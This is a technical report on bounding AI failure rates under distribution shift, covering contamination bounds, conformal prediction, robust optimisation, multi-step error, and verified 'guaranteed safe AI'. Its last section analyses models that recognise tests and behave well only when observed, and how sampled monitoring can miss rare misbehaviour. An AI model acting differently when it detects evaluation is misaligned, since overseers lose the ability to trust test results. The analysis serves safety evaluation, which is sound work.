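Limiting the number of untrusted documents protects a model during training, but people who deploy it also want to know how often it will fail in use. They usually estimate this from tests on inputs that differ somewhat from the real ones. If the tests show that the system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, a weaker limit, such as twice in 1,000, can still hold for the real inputs. A claim that the system never fails doesn't hold, because any contamination can include a failure.

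For anyone to be able to check a guarantee of this kind, it has to meet four conditions:

- The loss has a known maximum, since otherwise a single contaminated case can outweigh all the others.
- The guarantee states how large a shift it covers, and in which distance.
- Samples can bound the defect from above. This is true of a failure rate, but not of conditional mutual information given a continuous variable.
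- If the system has several parts or takes many steps, there is a rule for combining their errors.

### From test results to failures in use

Let L be a loss between 0 and 1, let P be the distribution of test inputs, and let P′ be the distribution of inputs in use, contaminated at rate ε. Then

average of L under P′ = (1 − ε) × (average under P) + ε × (average under Q).

Since L lies between 0 and 1, this implies that the two averages differ by at most ε, which is the bound from the start of the report. If L is 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of failure.

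Suppose a system passes 30,000 independent tests without a failure. If its failure probability were 0.0001, a run of successes this long would occur only 5 percent of the time, since 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So with 95 percent confidence, the failure probability on test inputs is at most about 0.0001. If contamination makes up 0.001 of the inputs in use, the bound rises to

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011.

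A million uses may then bring about 1,100 failures, of which 1,000 come from the contamination. More tests of the same kind hardly help.

| Tests without a failure | Bound on test inputs | Bound in use at ε = 0.001 | Expected failures in a million uses, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 1,100 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 1,010 |

After the first few thousand tests, it is more useful to find out which situations the tests leave out.

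Contamination does much less harm if it affects only the tests and the inputs in use are clean. Clean inputs then make up a fraction 1 − ε of the tests, so the failure rate in use is at most the failure rate in the tests divided by 1 − ε. The bound of 0.0001 rises to only about 0.0001001 at ε = 0.001, and to 0.0002 if half the tests are contaminated.

### Prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage

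*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, turns any model's predictions into intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. Suppose we want 90 percent coverage and have 999 records that the model was not trained on. The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, has three steps:

1. Compute the size of the model's error on each of these *calibration* records.
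2. Find the 900th smallest of the 999 errors.
3. Extend every new prediction by that amount on both sides.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration records and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If no errors are tied, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The interval contains the true value when the new error is among the 900 smallest, which happens with probability exactly 90 percent. The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

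The 90 percent is an average over cases, so the intervals could be wrong for every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the data. It is also an average over calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where it produces a set of possible labels instead of an interval. Over 1,000 random calibration sets of 1,000 images each, the mean coverage was 90.1 percent, but only 55 percent of the calibration sets gave coverage of at least 90 percent. A slightly higher threshold raised that share to 90 percent but also increased the average number of labels from 1.8 to 2.0.

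Coverage is the probability of an event, so the bound for losses applies to it when the new case comes from a slightly different distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) states that if the target coverage is 1 − α and the shift is at most ρ in total variation, the coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a bound that also works when the calibration records come from many different distributions. Let R(Z) be the list of all n + 1 errors, and let R(Zⁱ) be the same list after the new case swaps places with record i. Then

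coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) Σᵢ TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).

For independent records, each distance in the sum is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of record i and the new case. Suppose an event has a probability of 51 percent on even days and 49 percent on odd days, and nothing else changes. The distributions for any two days are at most 0.02 apart, so coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points. A bound based on the whole series' distance from exchangeability would be useless for a long enough series, because such a series is easy to tell apart from any exchangeable one.

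Barber and colleagues give older records less weight when the data drift. If the distribution moves by 0.0001 in total variation with each record, and each record has 99 percent of the weight of the next, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points. With equal weights on 10,000 records, the same bound gives no coverage guarantee. However, the unequal weights make the intervals less stable, because only about the latest hundred records count for much.

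In a test on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target coverage of 90 percent, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 percent and the weighted version 89.0 percent. Shuffling the records, which makes them exchangeable, raised the ordinary version's coverage to 89.9 percent, so the drift caused the shortfall.

Contaminated calibration data are a milder problem, for the same reason as contaminated tests. Barber and colleagues show that if the new case is clean, the probability of missing the true value is at most α/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05, a target miss rate of 10 percent can rise to about 10.5 percent. This worst case occurs when the model's errors on the contaminating records are tiny, for instance because those records leaked from the training set.

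Large outliers have the opposite effect. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the contaminating errors tend to be larger than the clean ones, coverage on clean cases stays at or above the target, but the intervals can get wider. If 5 percent of the calibration errors are enormous and the rest are normally distributed, coverage rises to 94.7 percent and the intervals widen by 18 percent. Once outliers make up more than 10 percent of the calibration errors, the intervals can become arbitrarily wide, so the method's breakdown point is about α.

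Clarkson and colleagues also give a sharper bound on the coverage loss: ε times the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the clean and contaminating errors. This distance is never larger than the total variation distance and is often much smaller. Between the rounded normal data described earlier and the original data, the total variation distance is 1, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is about 0.002. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the total variation bound of Barber and colleagues is vacuous but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still allows intervals with 90 percent coverage in large samples.

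### Preparing for the worst permitted shift

Instead of checking a finished system against a shift, one can choose the system with the shift in mind. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) picks the option θ with the smallest worst-case average loss over a set U of distributions, called the *ambiguity set*:

minimise over θ: sup over P′ in U of (average loss of θ under P′).

The supremum is also a certificate because it bounds the average loss under every distribution in U. In anchor regression, for example, U consists of shifts of limited size in known directions.

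If U contains all contaminations of P at rate ε, the worst-case average loss is (1 − ε) times the average loss under P plus ε times the maximum possible loss. Suppose one controller has an average loss of 0.010 in tests and a maximum of 1, while another has an average of 0.012 and a maximum of 0.2. At ε = 0.01, their worst-case average losses are 0.020 and 0.014, so DRO selects the second controller, but below ε ≈ 0.0025 it selects the first.

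The distance that defines U determines what the certificate covers. In the table, k is the largest rate at which the loss can change as a record moves.

| Limit on the shift | Changes it covers | Changes it leaves out | Largest rise in the average of a loss between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P′‖P) at most r bits | New frequencies for outcomes possible under P | New outcomes, however rare | √(0.35r) |
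| Total variation at most ρ | Any change to a fraction ρ of records | Small changes to every record | ρ |
| No record moves by more than η | Small changes to every record | A large change to a single record | kη |
| At most a fraction ρ of records move by more than η | Both of the above | Large changes to more than a fraction ρ | kη + ρ |

A KL limit in this direction therefore excludes most of Huber's model. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises such sets for leaving out too many relevant distributions and recommends sets based on moving probability. Total variation sets can have the same limitation. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), most of the literature on them allows only distributions that give no probability to outcomes impossible under the reference distribution. If the reference is the observed sample,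 such a set contains only reweightings of the observed records.

The size of the set also matters. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains, a Wasserstein set of radius zero gives the ordinary sample average. A large enough radius gives classical worst-case planning, which ignores how likely each scenario is.

The last row of the table is the *Lévy–Prokhorov* model. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, apply it to prediction intervals. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors and q the threshold, the worst-case coverage is

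F(q − η) − ρ.

If errors are standard normal, a threshold of 1.645 on the absolute error gives 90 percent coverage. If absolute errors can grow by η = 0.1 and a fraction ρ = 2 percent of them can change arbitrarily, coverage can drop to 85.8 percent. Raising the threshold to 1.85 restores 90 percent. Once ρ reaches 10 percent, no finite threshold is enough unless the errors have a maximum. Because η limits the change in the error rather than in the input, a small input change can exceed it if the model's output changes quickly with its input.

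Long and colleagues tested such corrections by calibrating on clean images and adding noise, blur or fog to the test images. With Gaussian noise, ordinary conformal prediction had 87 percent coverage at the mildest of five levels and 50 percent at the most severe. A corrected version with η = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02 kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels for all three kinds of damage and lost it at higher ones. The theory predicts this loss, because a drop from 90 to 50 percent means that the errors moved by at least 0.4 in total variation. Long and colleagues chose these limits by checking which values gave 90 percent coverage at the mildest level, which an analyst cannot do without labelled images from the new conditions.

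### Errors over many steps

If each step of a task goes wrong with probability at most 0.001, whatever happened before, the probability of at least one error in 500 steps can reach

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

It reaches this figure when the steps are independent. If 0.001 is only the average error rate at each step across all runs, the chance that a run contains an error can be as low as 0.1 percent, when all the errors fall in the same few runs, or as high as 50 percent, when no run contains more than one error. The 50 percent is the sum of the 500 per-step probabilities, which is a valid upper bound under any kind of dependence.

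Multiplying probabilities is riskier when safety depends on backups. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that detects objects with several different sensors. Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent. Both then miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If fog also blinds both in one case out of 10,000, they miss together about 100 times as often, even though the mutual information between their misses is only about 0.0005 bits. Approximate independence is therefore enough only if its error is small compared with the one-in-a-million probability the designer relies on.

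Long tasks also require a lot of testing. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a run has at least a 99 percent chance of containing no error takes about 300 times as many single-step tests as the run has steps, and every test must be error-free. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed more than a million steps correctly, and recommends estimating the success rate per step on a random subset of steps before a large run. This estimate is reasonable for the puzzle in the paper, because its steps are alike and the error rate stayed very stable as the puzzle was made larger.

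Many tasks are less uniform. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) studied language models acting as agents and found that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. Agents rarely recovered from a first error. A per-step error rate measured in short runs would therefore be too low for long ones.

But *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the opposite kind of departure. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 percent of single workflow segments. If segments failed independently, it would have completed 35 percent of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7 percent. Part of the difference is an artefact of grading, which skips some of the earlier checks on chains. The rest probably arises because a model that can handle the early segments of a workflow can usually handle the later ones too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful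 baseline, not an established law. In the alternative it describes, runs either go well or fail completely, for reasons that researchers cannot yet predict.

Recovery can matter more than the error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run that picks up an error with probability 0.03 per step. While the error remains, it causes the run to fail with probability 0.05 per step. Without recovery, only 11 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If each step corrects an existing error with probability 0.5, about 77 percent survive. These probabilities are illustrative, but a guarantee for long tasks should probably also specify how often the system detects and corrects errors.

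### Verifying a system against a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, in which a developer proves in advance that a system is safe, or at least proves a limit on its probability of causing harm. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
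- A *verifier* produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

A proof that a system meets its specification in a world model avoids the sampling error of tests, but it doesn't remove the difference between the model and the world. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. If the system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it does so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 500 steps, the guaranteed probability is 61 percent. Raising it to 99 percent over the same 500 steps requires ε to be at most 0.00002. For a system that makes one decision per second for a year, the same 99 percent guarantee requires ε to be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

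Such small error rates are more plausible if the world model doesn't have to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possible actions without probabilities, and verifying that the specification holds for every action in the set. The proof then holds for any mixture of those actions, so ε only has to cover the chance that someone takes an action outside the set. A larger set makes ε smaller but makes it harder to find a system that passes.

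The specifications at the end of this scale hold in every possible world, so they need no world model and have no ε. Like the order-invariance of a sum, they still hold when the inputs are contaminated. However, they can only describe how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and harm usually depends on what happens after the output.

The proposal also requires specifications to have a maximum level of satisfaction. Dalrymple and colleagues want this so that the system can satisfy its specification completely and then has no reason to keep optimising. The maximum also keeps the loss bounded, which the contamination bound requires.

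Critics may doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument shows only that accurate models can exist. An auditor also needs to understand them, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability and accuracy may conflict.

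ε also does not measure mistakes in the specification. If the specification's definition of harm leaves out some kind of harm, a system can satisfy the specification in every case and still cause that harm.

### Unknown shifts and unlimited losses

The analyst rarely knows ε, and the data do not determine it. A drop in coverage or a rise in failures can give only a lower bound on the size of the shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating total variation without access to the densities as impractical.

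Working backwards from a tolerable failure rate can still be useful. If the tests bound the failure rate at 0.0001 and users can tolerate 0.002, the guarantee holds for any ε up to 0.0019. Somebody then has to judge whether situations unlike the tests will make up less than about one in 500 uses. That judgement may be wrong, but it is easier to discuss than a claim that the system is safe.

Random checks during deployment can bound the failure rate without any assumption about ε. If an operator inspects 3,000 randomly chosen uses and finds no failures, then with 95 percent confidence the failure rate over that period was at most about 0.001. The method works only for failures that people can recognise and tolerate, and it gives no guarantee for the next period.

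Unlimited losses are harder to handle. If the maximum loss is M, contamination can add up to εM to the average loss, which is not a useful limit when a loss of M might be catastrophic. Sometimes an engineer can impose a maximum. If a bank limits a payment program to spending 10,000 dollars per use and enforces this outside the program, contamination at ε = 0.001 adds at most 10 dollars to the expected financial loss per use.

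Where no such cap exists, one can bound the probability of a catastrophe instead of its harm. But an additive bound raises that probability by ε, and an ε of 0.001 is a thousand times larger than an acceptable probability of one in a million. A limit on ratios would suit rare events better. If no event is more than twice as likely in use as in the tests, a probability of one in a million at most doubles. However, this assumes that no new kinds of events will occur in use, and people often fear those most. Additive bounds are suited to frequent failures that do limited harm. They help with catastrophes only if ε is about as small as the acceptable probability.

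### Adversaries and models that recognise tests

The bound holds even for the worst Q, including a malicious one, but an adversary can break the limit on ε. If a system receives ten million requests, an attacker who sends 10,000 of them makes up 0.001 of its use, and the bound does not prevent the attacker from sending a million. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Once someone has found an input that works, others can repeat it at will.

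An operator can limit the number of requests per user or seek a guarantee that holds for every input, but a failure rate on typical inputs cannot replace either.

People can also change their behaviour without any malice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety records. The system's own actions can cause further shifts, so the ε of a world model has to hold in the situations the system brings about, which may differ from those in which anyone has checked the model. For world models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification should also require the system to stay within the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate.

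A model that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently in use. Suppose a model identifies 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real uses for tests. The total variation distance between test inputs and real inputs is then at least 0.8, because the probability that the model takes an input for a test differs by 0.8 between the two. At that distance, a model that never fails a test could still fail in 80 percent of real uses. It may behave the same in both settings, but the test results cannot establish this.

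More tests of the same kind don't reduce that distance. Making tests harder to recognise reduces it, provided the tests also stop differing from real use in ways the developers haven't noticed. Inspecting a random sample of real uses afterwards is more reliable, because the model can't predict which ones the operator will pick. But the model may still behave well until a rare opportunity arises, and a sample of 3,000 uses will almost certainly miss something that happens once in a million. A proof about the system's behaviour doesn't depend on how the system acts when observed, which is one of the main reasons Dalrymple and colleagues prefer verification in the most dangerous cases. So far, developers have such proofs mainly for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, such as aircraft controllers.
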